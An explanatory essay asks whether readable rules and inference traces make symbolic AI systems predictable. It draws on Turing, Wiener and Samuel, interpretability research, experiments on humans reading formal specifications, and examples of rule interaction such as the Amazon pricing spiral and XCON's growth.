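# Whether Readable Rules and Inference Steps Make a Symbolic AI System Predictable

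## The question and the parts of a symbolic system

Symbolic artificial intelligence is the branch of AI in which a program stores knowledge as explicit statements and rules and acts by drawing inferences from them. A symbolic system that handles parcels might hold the statement "this parcel contains a lithium battery" and the rule "if a parcel contains a lithium battery, then it is hazardous". Both are readable, meaning that a competent person can state what each one means on its own. A neural network instead stores what it has learned as large arrays of numbers, and a single number usually means nothing to a reader.

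A system is predictable if somebody can know a stated fact about its behavior before it runs. That fact may be an exact output, a property that holds for every input, or a frequency. The question is whether being able to read all the parts of a symbolic system gives anyone that kind of knowledge about the whole.

### A rule base run by hand

The stored statements and rules of a symbolic system make up its knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, selects rules and applies them to derive new statements or actions. Early descriptions of the digital computer already make a similar division. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared the machine to a human clerk who calculates on paper and follows a book of rules that he has no authority to deviate from. In the machine, a store replaces both the paper and the book, an "executive unit" performs the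 individual operations, and a control makes sure that the instructions are followed correctly and in the right order. The knowledge base corresponds roughly to Turing's store, and the inference engine to the other two parts.

Suppose a depot routes its parcels with five rules:

1. If the parcel contains a lithium battery, then it is hazardous.
2. If the address is on an island, then the parcel must cross water.
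3. If the parcel has no route yet, is urgent and must cross water, then its route is air.
4. If the parcel has no route yet, is hazardous and must cross water, then its route is ship.
5. If the route is ship, then warn the customer of a delay.

A parcel arrives with three facts on its record: it contains a lithium battery, it is addressed to an island, and it is urgent.

An engine can run the rules forward, starting from the facts. On each cycle, it finds every unused rule whose conditions all hold, chooses one, and adds that rule's conclusion to the knowledge base. When several rules qualify, the engine needs a policy for choosing, which here is to take the lowest-numbered rule.

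| Cycle | Rules that qualify | Rule applied | Statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | The parcel is hazardous |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | The parcel must cross water |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 | The route is air |
| 4 | none | none | none; the run ends |

A record like this, which shows the rules the engine applied and their order, is called a trace. Readers can work back up the table to see why the parcel is on a plane. The engine applied rule 3 because the parcel was urgent and had to cross water, and it had used rule 2 and the address to conclude that the parcel had to cross water.

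The choice between rules did not affect the outcome in the first cycle, because the rule not chosen was still available afterwards, but it did in the third. Once the parcel had a route, rule 4 no longer qualified, rule 5's condition was never met, and the hazardous parcel was sent by air. If the programmer had listed rules 3 and 4 in the opposite order, the parcel would have gone by ship and the customer would have received a warning. Nobody could learn this from rule 3 or rule 4 alone, because it depends on the engine's policy for choosing between them.

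The engine can also run the same rules backward, starting from a goal. Suppose the goal is to establish whether the depot should warn the customer. The engine finds that rule 5 ends in that action, so "the route is ship" becomes the new goal. Rule 4 assigns that route if a parcel has no route, is hazardous and must cross water. The new parcel has no route. Rule 1 makes it hazardous because of the battery, and rule 2 sends it across water because of the address. Every branch ends in a recorded fact, so the answer is yes. The engine reaches it without using rule 3 or the parcel's urgency.

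The five rules and three facts therefore produce a warning only when run backward. The two engines differ because of the condition "has no route yet", which is true at the start but can become false at a later step. Without that condition, they would agree about the warning, but the forward engine would assign the parcel two routes. To know what the depot's system will do, a person has to read the engine as well as the rules.

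### The argument and the premise it leaves out

The case for expecting predictability from readable parts is short enough to set out in full:

1. A competent person can read each rule in the system and each step of inference.
2. The rules, the engine and the inputs together fix what the system does.
3. Therefore a competent person can foresee what the system will do.

The claim about reading seems sound, at least for rules as plain as the depot's. The claim that rules, engine and inputs fix the behavior holds with two qualifications, which come mostly from Turing's paper. First, Turing noted that some computers have a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die and store the result. The claim is true of such a system only if the throw counts as an input. Second, he distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its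 design, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine in perfect order prints something false. The claim is about the abstract machine, which by definition never has a fault.

The conclusion still does not follow. The first claim connects a person to the parts of the system, and the second connects those parts to the system's behavior, but neither connects the person to the behavior. The argument also needs the premise that the reader can work out, before the system acts, the consequences of what she has read.

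Some symbolic systems can clearly be predicted from their rules. A reader can work out what the depot system will do by hand in about a minute. Turing gave an even simpler example, a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one of its three positions. A small table covers every case, and Turing wrote that, given the table for a machine of this sort, it is possible to predict what the machine will do. He thought this was more practical than calculating the future of the universe from the position of every particle, because in a machine with sharply separate states a tiny error at the start does not grow into a huge one later.

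Turing then applied the same description to the computer at Manchester, which he estimated had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states. A person could not look up an entry in a table that large. Turing suggested that another digital computer could do the calculation if it were fast enough and had enough storage. This second computer can predict one run on one set of inputs, provided it finishes first. But the person still learns the outcome by waiting for a machine to produce it, and being able to read the table has helped only in building that machine.

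The missing premise, about working out consequences, holds for the wheel and fails for a person facing the Manchester computer unaided. Between the two, it has to be tested against the evidence case by case. The number of rules, the length of the chains of inference, and which fact somebody wants to know in advance will all matter. For rule languages above a certain expressive power, there are also questions about behavior that no general method can answer, however long it runs.

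### Turing on surprise

The belief that a machine that follows orders cannot surprise people is older than the electronic computer. In a memoir of 1842, Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing considered several versions of this objection to thinking machines, and he thought the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise" was a more direct challenge.

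Turing began his reply by saying that machines frequently surprised him, because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect or calculated hurriedly and took risks. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, then forget by the end of the experiment that he had assumed it. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that someone who calculates carelessly gets surprised. A defender of readable rules can answer that more careful calculation would have prevented the surprise.

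Turing's next argument is harder to answer. He traced the no-surprises view to a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone, the assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He granted that this assumption is often useful, but it is false, and people who forget this come to think there is no value in merely working out consequences from data and general principles. Turing mentions multiplying 3540675445 by 7076345687 as an operation a computer might carry out in one step. Anyone who learned long multiplication knows all the rules that determine the product, but hardly anyone knows the product without working it out.

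Delacroix (2017), in *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, objects that surprises of this sort are trivial, because failures of calculation are to be expected and come entirely from the person interpreting the machine's output. She contrasts them with surprises that come partly from another party's attempt to originate something, and she holds that current machines make no such attempt, any more than Babbage's engine did. The objection is a good defense of Lovelace on originality, but it doesn't support the argument from readable rules. That argument assumes that a reader can work out the rules' consequences, which is doubtful if we should expect human readers to fail at such calculations.

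Another of Turing's examples shows that access to explicit rules helps a good deal with prediction, even when the result isn't immediately obvious from them. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. Someone who had the program's instructions could calculate any reply by following them, though slowly.

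### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

Turing had treated working out consequences as labor. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, added that this labor has to be finished in time. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He also rejected the reassuring conclusion many drew from that belief, that people will always be able to correct a machine they made.

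Wiener accepted that people may well eventually understand the elements of behavior of any machine they can in principle build. But he saw no guarantee that they would do so in less time than the machine takes to operate, or within any given number of years. Human criticism of the machine may then be ineffective "until long after it is relevant". He gave the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it. If the boy had needed to look up the charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The apprentice and the owner both understand the instructions they gave, but they learn too late what those instructions lead to.

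Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as a leading example, replied that September, also in *Science*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage, and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the same line but keeps the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified.

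Let P stand for the rules, the engine and the inputs, and B for the behavior. When Samuel says that behavior is "derived", he claims that B follows from P, so no other source of behavior is needed. Turing claims that a person can know P without knowing B, even when B follows from P. These claims are compatible unless whoever puts P into a machine thereby knows everything that follows from it, an assumption Turing called a fallacy. Samuel's claim is about where behavior comes from, which matters when somebody wants to assign responsibility or find the faulty rule after the event. It does not imply that anyone could have predicted the behavior.

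Samuel's own program supports both claims. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. The program looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces, and worked back to the best move by assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for it. It adjusted the weights with experience. Samuel had specified every part of this procedure, including how the weights would change. Yet he could not predict the program's moves in the time a game allows, usually about thirty seconds a move for the machine, because if he could, he could have played those moves himself and done as well as the program did.

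Wiener's article was mostly about machines that learn, and a program that changes its own weights is harder to predict than a fixed set of if-then rules. But fixed rules can also be hard to predict. The rules of checkers are few and fixed, yet no procedure known in 1959 guaranteed a win or a draw. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve some 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener remarked that checkers and chess would be like ticktacktoe to an omniscient being, who would know the best policy in every detail, whereas human beings had not worked out the complete theory of either game. The human player knows the same rules as the omniscient being but not everything that follows from them, and the argument from readable rules leaves out the premise that a reader can work out those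 consequences.

Samuel never accepted Wiener's view of the danger. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier paper by Wiener. He described his late opponent's worries about automation as almost an obsession and judged them "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done since. That judgment concerns the harm computers had caused by 1981 and doesn't help anyone predict what a particular program will do next.

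## Reading a rule and predicting a system are different abilities

People who call a symbolic system transparent may mean that its parts are readable, its behavior is predictable, its results are traceable, or the whole system is simulatable. Results are traceable if somebody can follow, after a run, how the system got from its inputs to its answer. A system is simulatable if a person can work through it by hand in reasonable time and arrive at its output. A system can have some of these properties and lack others, and experiments suggest that people who can read a rule regularly fail to see its consequences.

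### Readable parts and a simulatable whole

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished two properties that writers on machine learning often conflate. He called a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which is roughly what it means for its parts to be readable. He called it simulatable if a person given the input and the model can step through every calculation that produces the output in a reasonable time. Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought human capacity was limited enough that people's estimates of a reasonable time could differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

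Samuel's checkers program had readable parts, but nobody could have simulated it by hand during a game. A person can simulate a tiny neural network by hand even if its parts aren't readable. A network with two inputs, two inner units and one output has nine adjustable numbers. Someone with a pocket calculator can work out its output in a couple of minutes, although none of the numbers means anything to her. Lipton denied that rule-based systems are interpretable by nature, arguing that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

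A decision tree arranges if-then rules as a series of questions, in which each answer determines the next. Lipton noted that a tree's size may grow much faster than the time it takes to use it. Suppose the depot replaced its five rules with a tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions about every parcel. A clerk could answer them for one parcel in a few minutes. But the tree would have 2²⁰ endpoints, about a million, and the clerk couldn't read them all to find out whether any sends a lithium battery by air.

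One answer to Lipton is to keep the model small. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand directly, and that these models are often as accurate as the opaque ones. Her main example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules for a set of data. Using records from Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether somebody will be arrested within two years:

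1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the list was about as accurate on the Broward data as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 factors that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. CORELS minimizes the share of cases a list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule in it. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin wrote that older methods, which add conditions one at a time, might use 200 conditions where 5 would work as well.

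This is good evidence that some decisions need only a model that a person can simulate, but its scope is narrow. COMPAS is opaque mostly because it is a trade secret, and Rudin thought that its published documentation described an interpretable model. Her claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offenses. She and Lipton disagree less than one would expect from their papers' titles, since both think a model's size matters and neither thinks that writing a model as rules is enough to make it interpretable. A symbolic system that has to store thousands of facts about medicine or law may have no equivalent with only three rules.

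### Following a result after the fact

Rudin also described large models whose individual decisions can be explained briefly. A lender's model might contain hundreds of combinations of conditions, each sufficient for a refusal, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. The full model could be several pages long, too long for anyone to simulate comfortably, but an applicant who meets one combination can trace her refusal to it without reading the rest. To predict an approval, however, someone has to check that none of the hundreds of combinations applies.

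A result can also be hard to predict even when it is easy to trace. Suppose a program looks for a divisor of 8,051 by trying one number after another and reports 83. A reader can confirm in half a minute that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but hardly anyone could have predicted 83 without doing the search.

People can trace how some neural networks reach a result even though nobody can read the networks' parts. Rudin described networks that classify a photograph of a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of stored training photographs and adding up the similarities. In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, participants looked at 607 sets of explanations from five networks of this general type and tried to say what each network had decided. They were right 85% to 96% of the time for four networks, but only 49% of the time for the fifth, in which one stored part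 can count toward several classes. The explanations came from completed runs, so the high scores show that people could follow the decisions but not that they could predict them.

A trace may include steps that did not contribute to the result. The depot's forward run began by marking the parcel as hazardous, which was not why it went by air. *No silver bullet*, an article on interpretable machine-learning models, similarly argues that an explanation read by hand from a decision tree or decision list can be correct and still contain any number of redundant conditions. A program can compute explanations without redundant conditions very efficiently.

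### Three kinds of fact to know in advance

Even a system as short as the Broward County list is easier to predict in some respects than in others.

A reader can work out an exact output in a few seconds, such as a prediction of arrest for a 30-year-old man with five prior offenses.

Establishing a property over all inputs takes more work, because the reader has to consider every kind of person the list could be applied to. She can work out from the four lines that nobody older than 23 with three or fewer prior offenses gets a prediction of arrest. She might not notice the odder fact that a woman with two prior offenses gets a prediction of no arrest at 20, arrest from 21 to 23, and no arrest again at 24. Each line is clear, but she can see this reversal only by combining them.

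How often the list predicts arrest depends on the ages and records of the people who come before the court, so a reader who has memorized the rules still needs data about the county to work it out.

The error rate can be the easiest fact to learn about a system with no readable parts. Lipton pointed out that the usual measures of performance require only a model's predictions and the correct answers. Someone can therefore estimate how often an opaque classifier will be wrong by testing it on a large, representative sample. The estimate holds only as long as new cases resemble the sample, and it doesn't identify which cases the classifier will get wrong.

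People can also simulate a system easily but fail to prove that a property holds for all its inputs. For example, one procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A child can follow these two rules, but mathematicians spent more than eighty years unable to settle whether every starting number eventually reaches 1, a question that dates from the 1930s. Other properties can be established for all inputs without simulation. If a depot has ten thousand rules, only those rules can assign routes, and none of them assigns a route by rail, a clerk can find out with a text search that no parcel will go by rail.

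### Misreading a single rule

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested the premise that a competent person can read each rule for linear temporal logic, a language that engineers use to state what a system must do over a series of moments. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including "always", "eventually", "in the next state" and "until". The project began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist introduce the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience caught.

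Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The students had all studied the logic in a university course. The researchers worked mostly in formal methods or AI and had all encountered it before.

| Participants | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
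| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many of the mistakes came from reading the logic as ordinary English. One formula was "if the red light is on, it is on again three steps later." Without "always" in front, it applies only to the first moment, but four of the researchers read it as a rule for every moment. About half of the 2021 students missed that "red until green" in this logic also requires the green light to come on eventually.

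Errors in writing formulas are more worrying for builders of symbolic systems, because the inference engine applies each formula as written. Participants had to express that a red light is on in exactly one state. Several wrote a formula meaning that at some point the light is on and afterwards stays off forever, which also allows it to flash on and off any number of times beforehand. Two researchers in formal methods and fifteen students made this kind of mistake, apparently because they read "eventually" as referring to the first time the light comes on.

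All the students took the same course at one university, and the study covers only one logic, whose treatment of time makes it harder to understand than the depot's plain conditions. So the error rates may not carry over to other rule languages. Still, each formula was only one line long, and most of the readers had the training expected of a "competent person".

### Working out one case

In other experiments, participants read rules that they could understand without special training and worked out what the rules implied for a particular case. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw a decision set (a collection of if-then rules) and some observations about an alien. The researchers recruited 900 people online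 and analyzed the answers of the 367 who had passed enough practice questions.

Lage and colleagues varied how long the rules were, how often conditions recurred, and how many newly defined concepts a reader had to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study of similar design, one such concept is "windy", which describes an alien that is checking the news or coughing, and later rules refer to it. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, each additional concept added about six seconds to the average time for a correct answer, while each additional line added about one second. Repeating conditions had no clear effect.

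This matters for symbolic systems because their rules routinely define concepts that other rules use. The depot's first rule classifies anything containing a lithium battery as "hazardous", and a later rule uses "hazardous" to choose a ship. Each such link may add more difficulty for a human reader than the length of the rule base suggests. Researchers nevertheless often measure interpretability by counting. For example, *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* scores sets of triage rules by the number of conditions, assuming that fewer conditions are easier to interpret.

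Participants in a study by Lage and colleagues answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept's definition was written out inside the rules that used it than when the concept had its own name and line. The researchers had expected separate definitions to help readers, as programmers usually assume they do. They suspected that separate definitions might make a rule set harder to scan, but they hadn't tested that explanation.

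More complex rules slowed participants down without clearly making them less accurate. The researchers told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already do the task and took their time. The type of question made more difference. Participants were usually quickest when they had to work out a recommendation from a set of observations. They were slower and less accurate when they had to say whether changing one observation would make a recommendation right or wrong. These "what if" questions are closer to predicting a system, which requires knowing how its behavior varies and not just what it does in one case.

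Being able to work out an output also doesn't mean noticing that it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the two versions gave matching prices for almost every apartment.

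People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions better than all the other participants. Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screens.

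Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. When they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who estimated the price themselves before seeing the model were also better at correcting it than participants in the earlier experiments. The experiments used arithmetic rather than if-then rules, and the participants were laypeople, so they don't show how well an engineer would do with a rule base. But they are some evidence against the assumption that people who can see how a system works will notice when it goes wrong.

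### Judging every case at once

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell from a set of rules if a system can ever do something bad, which is the ability that safety most often requires. They used signal temporal logic, which resembles the logic in the Greenman study but also refers to particular times and numerical values. Their 62 participants included members of the public and people recruited from formal methods research groups.

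Each participant judged 30 specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was a set of constraints on the robots' plans. Participants chose one of three answers for each: valid, because every plan that satisfied it would win the game; invalid, because some plan that satisfied it would lose; or invalid, because no plan could satisfy it. They earned money for correct answers.

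Participants averaged 45% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

Participants leaned toward judging specifications valid. They were right about valid specifications more often than not, but they misjudged most of those that allowed the robots to lose. Siu and colleagues suggested that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One winning plan shows that the robots can win, but to establish that they always win, a person has to rule out every losing plan. This mistake is especially bad in a safety check because it leads people to approve systems that can fail.

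Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of much practical help in spotting the errors. The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

Translating the symbols into English didn't measurably help either. Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither the length nor the nesting of the specifications significantly affected accuracy, although Siu and colleagues warned that all of theirs were simple compared with what most mobile robots need.

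They also searched publications from 2012 to 2022 to see how other researchers had supported the claim that such logics are interpretable, and found 25 relevant papers. Three cited social science research to support the claim, and none of the 25 had tested it on people other than the authors. The papers therefore add almost no evidence to weigh against the experiment, though this doesn't show that the claim is false.

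The participants were mostly beginners at an unfamiliar game, which may limit how far the results apply. Siu and colleagues acknowledged that the task was new to everyone and drew no direct conclusions about how well people check real robots. Formal methods experts rarely validate specifications by hand, and an engineer who has worked with one system for years knows things about it that nobody could learn in a short session. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (about 0.28).

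Older experiments that Siu and colleagues reviewed suggest that people trained in a formal specification language still misinterpret it. Students in a course on specification interpreted the symbols of the language Z correctly 89% of the time, but logical implications only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%. In separate studies, computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on habits from everyday language. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training did, and short courses helped them read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Siu and colleagues proposed that people who check rules might learn more from auditors and quality inspectors, who are trained to find cases that break a rule.

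The participants in these studies also worked without software that could search for a counterexample, which engineers often have. Such software might have caught many of the participants' errors. But Greenman and colleagues pointed out that if an engineer misunderstands a requirement and builds the same misunderstanding into both the system and the formula that describes it, the search will miss the error because the two agree.

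## How rules that are clear one by one interact

The participants in these experiments could see every rule they had to judge. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each used a pricing rule, and together the two rules raised the price of a textbook on fruit flies above $23 million. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) had to work out both rules by checking the listings each day.

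Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order, so it had to charge well above the going price.

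If bordeebook's price is p at the start of a round, profnath moves to 0.9983p and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983p, or about 1.2684p. Each round therefore raises the price by almost 27%, and after n rounds it is p × 1.2684ⁿ. When Eisen's lab noticed the listings, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook about $2.2 million. Bordeebook's peak of $23,698,655.93 was 10.78 times as high, which took ten more rounds, since 1.2684¹⁰ is about 10.78. The next day profnath dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed to $134.97. Had both rules kept running from there, bordeebook's price would have passed $23 million again after 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

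Neither rule shows this by itself, and profnath's looks like a price cut. Prices sink toward zero if the product of the two factors is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1. Given profnath's factor, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have sent prices upward. Eisen noted that onlookers could predict the sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit. Anyone who had both rules could multiply the factors, but most sets of rules don't reduce to a single multiplication.

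### Termination and confluence

A set of rules is terminating if the engine always runs out of rules to apply eventually, whatever facts it starts from. It is confluent if the final result doesn't depend on the order in which the engine applies the rules. The booksellers' rules were not terminating, and prices kept climbing until a person intervened.

A loop can also arise without any arithmetic. Suppose the depot keeps each parcel on one of three lists and moves it by these rules:

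1. If an urgent parcel is on the ship list, move it to the air list.
2. If a parcel with a lithium battery is on the air list, move it to the inspection list.
3. If a parcel is on the inspection list, move it to the ship list.

An urgent parcel with a battery circulates forever. Removing any one of the rules breaks the loop, so someone who checks them two at a time will find nothing wrong. Tests may also miss the loop, because parcels that are urgent or contain a battery, but not both, always stop moving.

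The next three rules always terminate, because each can fire only once per order, but they aren't confluent:

1. If the customer has an unused coupon, take $5 off the price.
2. If the customer is a member and has not yet had the member's discount, take 10% off the price.
3. If no discount remains and the price is above $40, add free insurance.

A member with a coupon orders a $50 item. If the engine applies the coupon first, the price falls to $45 and then to $40.50, and the parcel is insured. If it applies the member's discount first, the price falls to $45 and then to $40, and the parcel is not insured.

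The mathematician Max Newman proved in 1942 that a rule system that always terminates is confluent if, whenever two rules could fire next, the engine can still reach a common result after either choice. This makes confluence easier to check, because nobody has to compare complete runs.

### A cautious check for database rules

Databases often contain rules that react to changes in the data. *An overview of production rules in database systems* (Hanson and Widom, 1993) lists uses such as enforcing constraints, keeping derived data up to date and controlling versions. A change made by one rule can trigger another, so programmers need to know whether the chain will end. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes a 1995 warning by Aiken and colleagues that rule processing "can become a nightmare" for the programmer.

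*Behavior of Database Production Rules* (Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein, 1992) proposes a way to analyze such rules before running them. To check that the rules terminate, the method draws an arrow from one rule to another whenever an operation in the first could trigger the second. If the arrows form no loop, the rules must terminate, because every chain of firings eventually reaches a rule that triggers nothing.

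To check for confluence, the method takes pairs of rules whose order the programmer has not fixed and tests whether they commute, meaning that the engine gets the same result whichever it fires first. The method does not approve a pair if one rule could trigger the other or cancel its trigger, if one changes data that the other reads, or if both write to the same place. It also has to consider the further rules that each of the two might trigger.

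These checks are sound, meaning that they never approve a rule set that loops or depends on order. They aren't complete, because they fail to approve many rule sets that do neither. Suppose the depot repairs its three lists by restricting rule 1 to urgent parcels without a battery. No parcel can now circulate, but the method still warns of a possible loop. This is because each rule is still triggered by a change of list and still changes a parcel's list, and the method compares only which parts of the database the rules touch, not which parcels meet their conditions.

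An engineer can look at the suspected loop and declare it harmless, as Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein intended. But the engineer is then relying on human reading, as did the participants in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, who approved most of the losing specifications. A better method could eliminate many false alarms, but undecidability proofs show that no method can always be right for sufficiently expressive rule languages.

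### Exceptions that withdraw conclusions

In practice, people keep adding rules to a system, and the effect of an addition depends on the kind of reasoning the system does. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from some statements, it still follows after somebody adds more. In non-monotonic reasoning, a system can draw a conclusion because it lacks information to the contrary, and must withdraw it if that information arrives. The condition "has no route yet" in the depot's original rules is a small example.

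Consider three more rules:

1. A parcel goes through the sorting machine unless it is known to be fragile.
2. A parcel that goes through the sorting machine leaves tonight.
3. A parcel that leaves tonight arrives on Friday.

A box of mugs comes in from a pottery. Nothing in the knowledge base marks it as fragile, so the system concludes that it will go through the machine, leave tonight and arrive on Friday. Then an employee adds the rule "everything from the pottery is fragile". The system can no longer draw any of these conclusions, although the new rule mentions neither the machine nor the date. If another employee amends the rule to exclude boxes packed in foam, the system again concludes that some of the pottery's boxes will arrive on Friday.

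Designers accept this because it keeps the rules shorter and easier to read. Without "unless it is known to be fragile", rule 1 would have to list every kind of parcel that can safely go through the machine, and somebody would have to revise it for each new product. But with the shorter rule, nobody can check a conclusion by looking only at the rules used to derive it. A reader who has derived a conclusion from twenty rules can ignore the other six thousand if the knowledge base is monotonic, but in a non-monotonic one she also has to know that none of them supplies an exception.

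Exceptions can conflict, too. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. In the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980, these rules yield two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. The system's answer depends on how its engine selects between them, as with the air and ship rules in the depot's original system.

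### XCON grows

The best-known record of a large rule base comes from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which let customers assemble computers from hundreds of optional components. A program called R1, later XCON, checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes the program's first two years. Configuring one computer typically took about 1,000 steps, and each step had an average of three ways to continue.

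R1 relied heavily on a policy of choosing the more specific of two qualifying rules, meaning the one that matched all of the other's facts plus some more. Adding a rule for a special case could therefore stop a general rule from firing, even though nobody had edited the general rule.

Digital tested R1 on 50 orders in late 1979. Six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and people at the company expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But from May to December 1980, the people supervising it in the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: incorrect rules, missing rules, faulty component descriptions, faulty input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Roughly one order in six had therefore exposed an incorrect or missing rule. McDermott attributed this to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of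 the possible orders.

The rule base grew quickly, apart from one rewrite. The right-hand column below gives the number of pairs of rules that could in principle interact, n(n − 1)/2 for n rules.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | 31,125 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 280,875 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | 124,750 |
| December 1980 | 850 | 360,825 |
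| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 |

Most of these pairs never affect each other, so the column greatly overstates how much a maintainer has to check. But it leaves out problems that arise only when three rules interact, like the parcel that circulates among three lists.

McDermott's account supports both sides of the argument about readable rules. He found that adding knowledge piece by piece was likely to leave a rule base convoluted and harder to understand. The rewrite removed about 150 rules by eliminating redundancy, finding generalizations and simplifying the program's strategies. Yet two unplanned capabilities added later, reconfiguring incomplete orders and obeying customers' special requests, needed virtually no changes to the existing rules.

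Six years later, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year and that XCON, though it performed satisfactorily, was becoming increasingly difficult to change. The growing difficulty is better evidence of interaction between rules than the amount of change, which isn't itself a sign of trouble with rules. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, saw nearly the same pace at AT&T, in a system built on a different kind of language, because the products themselves kept changing.

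Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called XCON's maintenance a nightmare. They wrote that one of the main difficulties with large rule bases is that nobody has clearly specified each rule's job. A maintainer may understand a rule's conditions and action without knowing whether it is there to place a component, move the program to its next task or stop another rule from firing.

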